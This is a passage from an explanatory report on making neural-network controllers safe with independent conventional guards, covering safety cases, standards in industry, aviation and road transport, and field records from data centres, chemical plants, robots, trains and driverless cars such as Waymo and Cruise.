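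The monitor can also freeze by itself. The switch should therefore leave the network in control only while the monitor keeps sending the switch a signal, such as a pulse every 50 milliseconds. If the monitor freezes, the pulses stop and the backup takes over. If the monitor instead had to send a signal to take control away from the network, a frozen monitor would leave the network in control indefinitely.

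### Running calculations twice

Isolation does not prevent random hardware faults. Radiation can flip a bit in a processor or memory chip and change a weight or a result. If the guard can stop any wrong command, it can also stop those caused by a flipped bit in the accelerator, so the designer mainly has to protect the guard's own hardware. The accelerator needs protection too if the network is part of a safety function, or if extra interventions by the guard would be too disruptive.

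*Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) describes the usual methods, including *lockstep*, in which two processors run the same instructions at almost the same moment while a circuit compares their results. Anti-lock brakes often use such processors. If the two disagree, the system normally resets, and the driver has to brake without it.

A reset is a poor response when one of an accelerator's 128 processing elements makes a single error. Engineers can instead run the calculation on two separate units, or twice on the same unit, and repeat it if the results differ. Running it twice on one unit saves hardware, but a 30-millisecond calculation then takes at least 60 milliseconds, and a permanent fault may produce the same wrong result both times. Assessors have trouble judging the accelerators' built-in protection because the two largest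 makers of graphics processors for such uses do not always publish the details.

Doran and Veljanovska try to reduce the overhead by protecting only part of a network. In their example, the protected part does each multiplication twice and checks whether a sign's outline is an octagon. The system accepts the answer "stop sign" only if the outline matches. This check can reject a false stop sign, but it cannot by itself recover a real one that the rest of the network has missed. They have tested only parts of the idea, and they cite an earlier study's conclusion that protecting only some layers cannot guarantee reliable execution.

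Running a network twice also does nothing about errors that it learned in training, because both runs repeat them.

### The safety case for a guarded network

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For a warehouse robot with a network that steers and a lidar guard that brakes, the top claim might be that the robot will hit a person in its warehouse less than once in a million hours. The argument is that a collision requires both a dangerous command from the network and a failure by the guard to stop the robot in time. The table shows the supporting claims.

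| Claim | Evidence before approval | Warning sign in service |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor triggers early enough | Proof of the switching rule; measurements of the longest delay | Smaller gaps between stopped robots and obstacles |
| The brakes can stop the robot from any state in which the guard may take over | Calculations, and tests on the most slippery permitted floor | Longer stopping distances in weekly brake tests |
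| The network cannot disable the guard | Analysis of the isolation; tests with full memory and frozen software | Monitor checks that finish late |
| The network and the guard rarely fail from the same cause | Separate sensors; a search for shared parts | Lidar faults at the same time as network errors |
| The network makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours | 3,000 failure-free hours of testing | More interventions than expected |
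| The robot stays in the conditions that the other claims assume | Site rules and floor inspections | Wet floors, or new kinds of obstacle |

Without the guard, the network would have to make less than one dangerous error in a million hours, and testing for this would take 3 million failure-free hours instead of 3,000. The developers would also have to argue that the training data cover every relevant scene and that the network will do as well on new scenes as in tests. EASA calls this kind of work *learning assurance*.

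A guard also changes the assessor's job, which becomes looking for hazards that the guard would miss, such as an obstacle too low for the lidar to detect. Without the guard, the assessor would have to look for any scene that the network might misread, and nobody can list all of those scenes.

Lee and colleagues note that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may change a model in ways the owner can't control. Such surprises mainly cast doubt on the claims about error rates and shared causes if the robot has a guard, but they cast doubt directly on the top claim if it doesn't.

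### Updating the network

Engineers who retrain a network have to measure its error rate again, test it together with the guard and look for new shared causes of failure. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that even *fine-tuning*, training an existing network further for a particular task, makes earlier validation obsolete. For the warehouse robot, engineers also have to check how much time, memory and power the new network uses on the robot's own computer, and whether its outputs changed when the developers converted it to run there. They have to repeat both checks when the robot gets a new computer, even if the weights stay the same. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which evidence still holds after a change of hardware.

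The proofs for the guard and its isolation remain valid after an update if they allow for anything the network might do. The main remaining obstacle to updating the network freely is the claim about its error rate, but the designer can enforce a limit on that too. Suppose a robot works 720 hours a month, and its software reinstates the previous network after the guard's second intervention in a month. The new version can trigger the guard at most twice in 720 hours, or about 2.8 × 10⁻³ times an hour. If the guard fails on 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, as in the earlier calculation, the new version causes at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, which is within the top claim.

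This limit has two weaknesses. False alarms also count as interventions, so if they are too frequent, every new version will be removed within days. More seriously, the software cannot count errors that the monitor misses, and Terrosi and colleagues showed that retraining the network can make a monitor less effective. It is therefore safest to update the network freely only when the guard is proven to handle every command the network could give. With a weaker guard, engineers can also run the new version in the background first, although it will be tested only in situations that the old version gets into.

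### Safety performance indicators

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a limit that warns engineers when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. The last column of the table lists possible indicators for the robot.

Accidents are too rare to reveal promptly that the hazard rate has risen. If a fleet of these robots worked 10,000 hours a month with 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, it would have one collision in about 76 years on average. If the rate became ten times as high, the engineers might still wait more than seven years for the first collision.

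Interventions reveal a problem much sooner. At one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the guard should make about 10 necessary interventions a month across the fleet. If the engineers investigate whenever there are 17 or more of these in a month, chance alone will cause an unnecessary investigation about once every three years. If the network's error rate doubles, they have a 78% chance of noticing within the first month.

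Fewer interventions can also be a bad sign. A guard with a dirty lidar may intervene less often because it is missing obstacles. Engineers therefore need indicators for the guard too, such as its lidar's daily measurement of the distance to a fixed wall.

When an assumption fails, Ullrich and colleagues suggest either narrowing the conditions of use until it holds again or changing the system. For the robots, this could mean lowering the speed limit the same day and retraining the network later. EASA's concept paper similarly calls for aviation companies to monitor events in service for trends that might reduce safety margins.

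### Approval in industry and road transport

Guards are the design most clearly recognized in industrial standards. The scope of TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and a network that cannot affect those functions counts as level D. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements as well as guidance. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, these will also cover using non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The June 2026 workshop slides in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still list TS 22440 as a draft. Engineers will have to use it with existing functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 will probably still determine how much risk reduction they can claim for a conventional guard.

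The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers networks whose weights stay fixed. A network that only runs the machine is outside this category if a conventional guard performs all the safety functions, which gives manufacturers a reason to use one.

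For road vehicles, ISO (2024) published PAS 8800, which covers AI and builds on ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. ISO 26262 itself provides the clearest way to get credit for a guard, because it allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent components. In the extreme case, the guard meets the whole requirement at the strictest level, and the network needs only ordinary quality control. But the guard must then be able to meet the requirement alone, which is difficult if it has to find pedestrians.

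### Approval in aviation

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much it does without a person. EASA describes four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person.
- **Level 2:** AI makes decisions or acts automatically under a person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A separate scale, the development assurance level, runs from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. In Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), EASA says it will initially accept no networks at levels A or B.

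Under Issue 02, developers who cannot fully explain a network or assure its training may reduce the remaining risk by monitoring its output and recovering through a traditional backup. They may have to show that the monitor and backup are independent of the network, and they cannot use them to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in security. Biondi and colleagues go much further, arguing that a guarded network can stay out of certification altogether.

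According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither EASA nor the FAA lowers a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. A guard may still help indirectly, because engineers following ARP4754B, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, consider the architecture when they assign levels. If a catastrophe would require both the network and an independent level A guard to fail, the network might qualify for level C, which EASA is willing to consider. ASTM F3269, described earlier, credits the guard more directly by accepting less assurance for the network.

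The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover networks up to level C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It leaves the system-level standards as they are, so any credit for a guard would have to come from ARP4754B.

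For now, the FAA decides on approval case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D and pilots can ignore its advice, but it still had to meet the full requirements for that level.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and covers Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the proposal covers safety risk mitigation, EASA's term for measures such as monitors and backups, so guards will probably have some role. The amount of credit they will receive is not final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.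 AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not come out by September.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and networks that learn by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. According to an unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent "operational oversight system" could replace a human supervisor at Level 3. The summary also describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers would have to show that the AI makes flying safer overall, so adding a guard would not be enough.

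## Uses where stopping is safe: industrial plant, robots and trains

In industrial plants, many robots and most trains, ordinary sensors can measure at least some of the hazards, and the system can reach a safe state in time. The safe state isn't always a standstill. An unnecessary intervention also has far worse consequences in some of these systems than in others.

### Data-centre cooling

A data centre overheats if its cooling stops, so the safe state is cooling more than necessary. Conventional controllers tend to do this, so they are a convenient backup, and thermometers can detect when a neural network is cooling too little.

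From 2016 a neural network recommended cooling settings to staff at Google's data centres, and by 2018 an AI system was applying them directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that every five minutes the networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain and chose the most efficient of those within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the choice against a second set of limits. If the AI broke a limit, the control system switched smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

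The energy saving rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These figures come from Google and compare the cooling with its past performance, so other changes may have contributed. Google had earlier reported a 40% saving from the recommendations alone. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised that claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

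*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later study, from 2022, that compared a learned controller with the existing chiller controllers in two commercial buildings. The learned controller used 9% and 13% less energy and met the comfort limits about as often. It rejected any action whose predicted result came too close to a limit, and handed control back if no acceptable action remained. This check works only if the predictions are right. In an office, the worst likely result is discomfort, but a data centre would also need a check based on measured temperatures.

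In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a deep network direct control of the air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. In a room with 11 units, such a network sets the fan speed and water valve of each. It learned from records of the existing controllers, because experiments on a working data centre would have been too risky. In 2,000 hours of tests it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and never broke a safety or operating limit. By the 3/p rule, this shows only that violations happen less often than about once in 670 hours.

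Training only penalised the network for high temperatures, and correcting its commands afterwards seems to work better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports on a controller that first imitated existing behaviour and then had its commands corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that relied on penalties. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes combining a filter that corrects commands with a test of each new controller on a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the data centre. The filter still has to handle problems that the simulation doesn't reproduce, because the test can't reveal them.

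### Chemical plants and refineries

One of the longest records comes from a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The company gave this task to a controller that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company introduced it:

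1. Engineers studied the controller's behaviour in the simulator, and trained it further if they could not explain its actions.
2. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted settings by hand.
3. The controller then operated the valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control.

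In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. It has been in routine service for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

These figures come from the plant's owner, in an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. Even if they are accurate, the four-year record covers only about 35,000 hours, about 12% of the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support even the weakest SIL 1 claim. The engineers also installed a new version in April 2022, so the record does not all apply to one version. It is good evidence that the plant keeps producing, but it could not justify removing the interlocks.

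Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they should stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A person can mistake an original command for a dangerous one. An interlock avoids this mistake because it reacts only to the state of the plant.

The Yokkaichi controller is a learned model that uses kernel functions rather than a deep network. The safety argument would be much the same for a network, because the interlocks do not depend on how the controller works. Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission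 multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the plant initially used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, though the evaluation was still under way.

Other controllers handle larger processes. ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, and the AI company Preferred Networks put an AI system in continuous control of a butadiene extraction unit in Kawasaki in January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023). A year later they did the same for a crude-oil distillation unit. According to ENEOS (2024), the second system monitors 24 key quantities, using as many as 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once. Both announcements report better efficiency than manual operation, but neither describes the guards or gives a failure rate. They show that learned control of a large process is practical but give little evidence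 of its safety.

### What nuclear regulators accept

When AI controls equipment directly, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators want something more robust to handle its errors. An arrangement like Yokkaichi's might therefore suit a nuclear plant's ordinary controls, provided the reactor's separate trip system stays as it is.

The network also must not make trips more frequent, because even a harmless trip is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity production for each day it is off.

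A network inside the trip system would be much harder to defend, because comparing a pressure reading with a limit requires no learning.

### Robots with certified distance sensors

Many robots now learn their movements instead of following a programmed path. Some use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for the robot's joints. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that filters for harmful text do not check whether a movement is physically safe, and that a harmless-sounding instruction can lead to a dangerous action. They recommend checking commands during operation and adding hardware safeguards. Zheng and colleagues would not let such models control a machine directly.

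A guard can protect people from a robot's moving arm without any information about the robot's task. Suppose the arm moves at up to 1 m/s and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The guard takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres before the arm is still.
- The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres while braking.

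The guard therefore has to act when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. If the arm is moving at 0.25 m/s, the same brakes stop it in 0.1 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.36 metres. So the guard can slow the arm as someone approaches and stop it only when the person is very close. This calculation does not depend on the learned policy, as long as a separate safety controller enforces the speed limits.

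Sensory Robotics' SR-1, launched in June 2026, works this way. It builds a three-dimensional safety zone around an existing industrial robot, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026). Another new guard, Sonair's ADAR sensor, measures distance with ultrasound. All About Industries describes it as a layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI that independently checks the space around the robot.

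The ADAR certificate, published by Sonair (2026), shows how a safety rating is based on the expected rate of hardware failures. Assessors expect 2,951 dangerous failures in a billion hours. The sensor detects 2,801 of these itself, leaving 150 undetected, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2. These figures do not include cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person, so assessors have to examine that possibility separately.

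Distance sensors also protect against only some hazards. They can keep a household robot from hitting a child, but cannot stop it from handing the child a knife. No simple instrument detects that hazard, so a designer would have to limit which objects the robot can reach or rely on a network to recognise the dangerous ones.

### A neural network certified to SIL 1

Distance sensors usually cannot tell a person from a pallet, so they stop machines for both. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) says that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. A camera with a neural network could reduce unnecessary stops by reacting only to people.

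The Czech company Invanta sells such a sensor, called NeuraSafe. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind with this certification. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certification to the testing organisation TÜV. It gives an example in which the sensor slows a robot when someone enters an outer warning zone and stops it when someone enters the critical zone. The sensor can also keep a machine from starting while someone is inside. Brno Region adds that the line can keep running while a forklift collects material, because the network distinguishes people from material.

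The certificate is notable because existing safety standards do not recommend AI techniques for safety-critical systems, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out. However, SIL 1 is the lowest level and allows up to about one dangerous failure in 11 years of continuous operation.

Invanta's announcement gives no failure rate and does not specify what lighting, distances or clothing the certificate covers. A buyer needs those conditions because the network's error rate depends on them. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom (2026), gives an example from weld inspection in which the developers specified the brightness of the images, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 millimetres.

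A white paper by Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, still says that technical and legal problems prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. NeuraSafe is an exception, but one product at the lowest level doesn't show that these problems are solved. The institute's own prototype, described in *PROTECT*, combines AI with rule-based detection.

A designer can also combine a certified distance sensor, which stops the robot when anything is very close, with an AI detector, which slows it earlier when a person approaches. If the AI misses the person, the distance sensor still stops the robot, but later and more abruptly. The designer must therefore set the sensor's trigger distance for the robot's full speed, because the AI may not have slowed it.

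### Robots that cannot simply stop

Cutting the power makes many robot arms safe, because brakes lock their joints, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Even if its joints locked, a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above its ankles that was leaning by 2 degrees when its control stopped would be leaning by about 30 degrees one second later.

A walking robot also has to step to the right place before it can stand still. At 1 m/s, the same robot would have to place a foot about 0.3 metres ahead of its centre of mass. Its emergency stop therefore needs sensors, motors and a balance controller that are all as reliable as the safety function requires. A designer might instead have the robot sit or kneel, if it has enough time and space.

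The German university RPTU describes a project that aims to build a SIL 3 safety computer for humanoid robots, with person detection at SIL 2 and safe control of more than 50 joint movements. These goals give some idea of how much equipment a humanoid needs for a function that a fixed arm can perform with brakes.

Loads cause similar problems. A gripper that opens when the power fails will drop whatever it is holding, so designers often use springs to keep it closed. A mobile robot with a tall load can tip over if it brakes too hard. If the load's centre of mass is 1.2 metres high and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels, the robot starts to tip at about 2.5 m/s². Limiting the braking to 2 m/s² avoids this. But the robot then needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, compared with 0.4 metres at 5 m/s², so its scanner has to detect people earlier.

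### Trains and the limits of onboard sight

Railways already have strong conventional safeguards. Interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, and automatic train protection enforces speed limits. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where both functions have to meet SIL 4 and door control has to meet SIL 3. A neural network could choose a train's speed within the enforced limits to save energy, and a bad choice would waste electricity or make the train late.

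Driverless metros can run without a neural network to monitor the track, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep most obstacles away. Regional lines have level crossings, animals and fallen trees, so a driverless train there needs a system that detects obstacles.

The German research project safe.trAIn worked on driverless regional trains. Its design adds a perception system, an incident prevention module, a digital map and a remote control centre to conventional signalling (safe.trAIn, 2025). The project names obstacle detection in a natural environment as the main technical challenge. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles, and use it only where safety does not depend on it, such as predicting faults in track equipment.

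Even with a perfect network, the brakes would limit how quickly a train could stop. The figures in the table are based on a one-second delay and braking at 1 m/s², which is fairly strong for a train.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 73 m |
| 80 km/h | 269 m |
| 120 km/h | 589 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,032 m |

If the sensors can detect a person 300 metres away, this train can stop in time only if it is travelling at 85 km/h or less. At 160 km/h, it would slow only to about 138 km/h before hitting the person. Where a curve hides the track, the safe speed is even lower. Slow movements in depots are therefore a better place to start, and safe.trAIn's slides list projects for depots and shunting.

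Human drivers have the same problem, which is why railways rely on signals, fences and crossing barriers instead of sight. An obstacle detector would therefore have to replace only what a driver contributes, so its target could be less strict than SIL 4. To set that target, engineers would need to know how often drivers prevent collisions by seeing an obstacle.

### Measurable hazards and the cost of unnecessary stops

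The learned controllers that have progressed furthest are in cooling and chemical plants, where simple instruments can measure the main hazards. These controllers took over tasks that affect efficiency, while the conventional protection stayed in place. In obstacle detection on an open railway, no simple instrument can measure the hazard, so the network itself has to find it. NeuraSafe shows that a network can sometimes do this as a certified safety function, but so far only at SIL 1.

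The harm from an unnecessary intervention depends mainly on what the guard does. If it returns control to the previous method, the owner loses only the savings during that time. At Yokkaichi, one day a month of manual control would reduce the average steam saving from 40% to about 39%.

Stopping a production line costs more. If six forklifts an hour each stop a line for 30 seconds, the line loses 5% of its production time. A detector that ignores forklifts recovers this time, but it must not classify a driver who climbs out as part of the forklift.

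On a railway, a stopped train can delay the trains behind it, and emergency braking can injure standing passengers. Suppose an obstacle detector checks ten images a second and raises one false alarm per million images. A fleet of 50 trains, each running 15 hours a day, would make about 27 unnecessary stops a day. Slowing down first and checking again would prevent some of these stops, but at higher speeds the train may not have enough distance left to stop if it waits for the second check.

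## Uses that must keep running: road vehicles and aircraft

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a crash, and an airliner cannot stop until it has landed. If the network controlling such a vehicle fails, the backup has to keep driving or flying until stopping is safe.

### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

When an automated car cannot continue its journey, it performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which should end in the safest stop it can still reach. Better stopping places generally require more working equipment:

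- **Braking in a straight line** requires only brakes, but the car may leave its lane on a bend.
- **Stopping in the lane** also requires steering and lane detection.
- **Stopping on the shoulder** requires the car to find a gap in the traffic beside it.
- **Driving to the next exit** requires almost everything that normal driving does.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, sets out what the car must do when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car waits at least 10 seconds after the request, then normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres while waiting and another 163 while braking, so the system has to keep driving for about 19 seconds after the request.

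A backup is less likely to fail if it only has to run for a short time. Suppose the main system and the backup each fail once in 1,000 hours of driving, and reaching the next exit takes 100 seconds. The backup then has a 1 in 36,000 chance of failing on the way, so both fail together about once in 36 million hours. If the same two systems flew an airliner three hours from the nearest airport, both would fail together about once in 333,000 hours. These figures assume that the failures are independent and that the backup has no hidden fault when it takes over.

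### Parallel driving systems

Nvidia's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete sets of driving software, called stacks, side by side. A learned stack turns sensor data into a driving plan. Nvidia says the other, a conventional safety stack, adds redundancy and safety limits.

The conventional stack can reject a plan that would hit something in its own model of the road. But like other guards in city traffic, it normally needs neural networks to build that model. Nvidia's description does not include the rate at which both stacks miss the same pedestrian, so the safety benefit is only a claim for now. The driver must also supervise the car as the final backup.

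Mobileye separates the sensors instead, with one channel using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described earlier, limits the car's actions. Separating the sensors should help when low sun blinds the cameras. It helps less with a traffic light or a police officer's hand signal, because radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a light and give much less detail of a hand.

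Mobileye's researchers have also proposed combining three systems. A primary system plans the drive, a guardian accepts or rejects the plan, and a fallback supplies another plan if the guardian rejects the first. The combination is unsafe only if at least two of the three are wrong. As with any redundant networks, the benefit depends mainly on how independent their errors are, and Mobileye would have to demonstrate that independence on the road.

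Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likewise says that several kinds of sensor are indispensable and that cameras alone are not enough. The company's driving record is evidence for the system as a whole, but does not show how much each sensor contributes.

### What automatic emergency braking covers

Automatic emergency braking is the most common guard on the road. It divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to estimate the time until a collision, and brakes if that time is too short. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so the system has to act at least 1.25 seconds before the predicted impact. Acting much earlier would cause false alarms, because drivers often steer around an obstacle at the last moment.

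According to Waymo's safety data page, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Such crashes are about a quarter of the total, so it prevents roughly one crash in eight. It is much less effective against crashes between cars that cross paths at a junction. A 2022 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, found that systems that detect pedestrians had no clear benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

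Automatic emergency braking is still worth having even if it sometimes fails to help, because the driver is then no worse off than without it. In a driverless car, something else would have to handle the situations it misses.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes.

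In the table of results, the first two counts for Waymo and the intervals are calculated from the published figures, with the human rates treated as exact.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

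Chance cannot explain differences this large, but the comparison could still be unfair. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore made a separate comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

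The estimated safety benefit depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. Even a deliberately unfavourable comparison, between Waymo's own count of 0.67 and the lower human figure, gives a 47% reduction. The benefit therefore seems real, although its size is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

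Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. But empty cars don't explain why Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, because airbags still inflate in an empty Waymo.

Unnecessary braking might cause more rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. In Waymo's own figures, injuries fell by 48% in rear-end crashes, compared with 96% in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the data do not show how many of them followed a false alarm.

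### Why fatal crashes are harder to judge

The human drivers in the IIHS study had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have had only about one in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove, so Waymo's having none is weak evidence. Over 271 million miles, they would have had about six.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the distance driven too short for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes with a serious injury or death. If two of the three were fatal, the reduction in fatal crashes would be about 67%, but the interval would run from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase. The count of three could also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report.

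Waymo has also studied fatal crashes by reconstructing ones that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations include only situations that human drivers got into, so they cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

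### The Cruise accident

The Cruise accident mentioned earlier happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which was to pull over. The taxi dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further.

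Stopping at the side of the road is normally safer than blocking a lane. In this case the car was already in the safest state available, and pulling over caused a new hazard. The designers could have required the car to stay still after any collision that might involve a person, and Cruise later changed its software to do this in similar cases. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor bump, which is a much smaller harm.

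Regulators also accused Cruise of failing to fully disclose the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls mostly concern behaviour that rarely leads to a crash and therefore hardly affects its statistics.

| Recall | What the cars did | What followed |
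|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed school buses with flashing red lights | Most of the known violations came after the software fix |
| May 2026 | Drove onto flooded roads | Another recall |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones, with 13 incidents in April and May | Waymo suspended freeway trips until a software update |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo suspended freeway trips again |
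| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | No remedy by the end of November |

The school-bus case shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix works. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November 2025, but a year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

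If an updated car still passed one in every 500 stopped buses, engineers would have to watch about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. A partial fix can therefore look complete in a small test.

The freeway cases were similar. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes the first suspension. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the software had either failed to recognise a construction zone or given priority to avoiding another hazard.

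After Waymo resumed freeway trips, its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's November recall for closed lanes covered all 4,488 of its cars.

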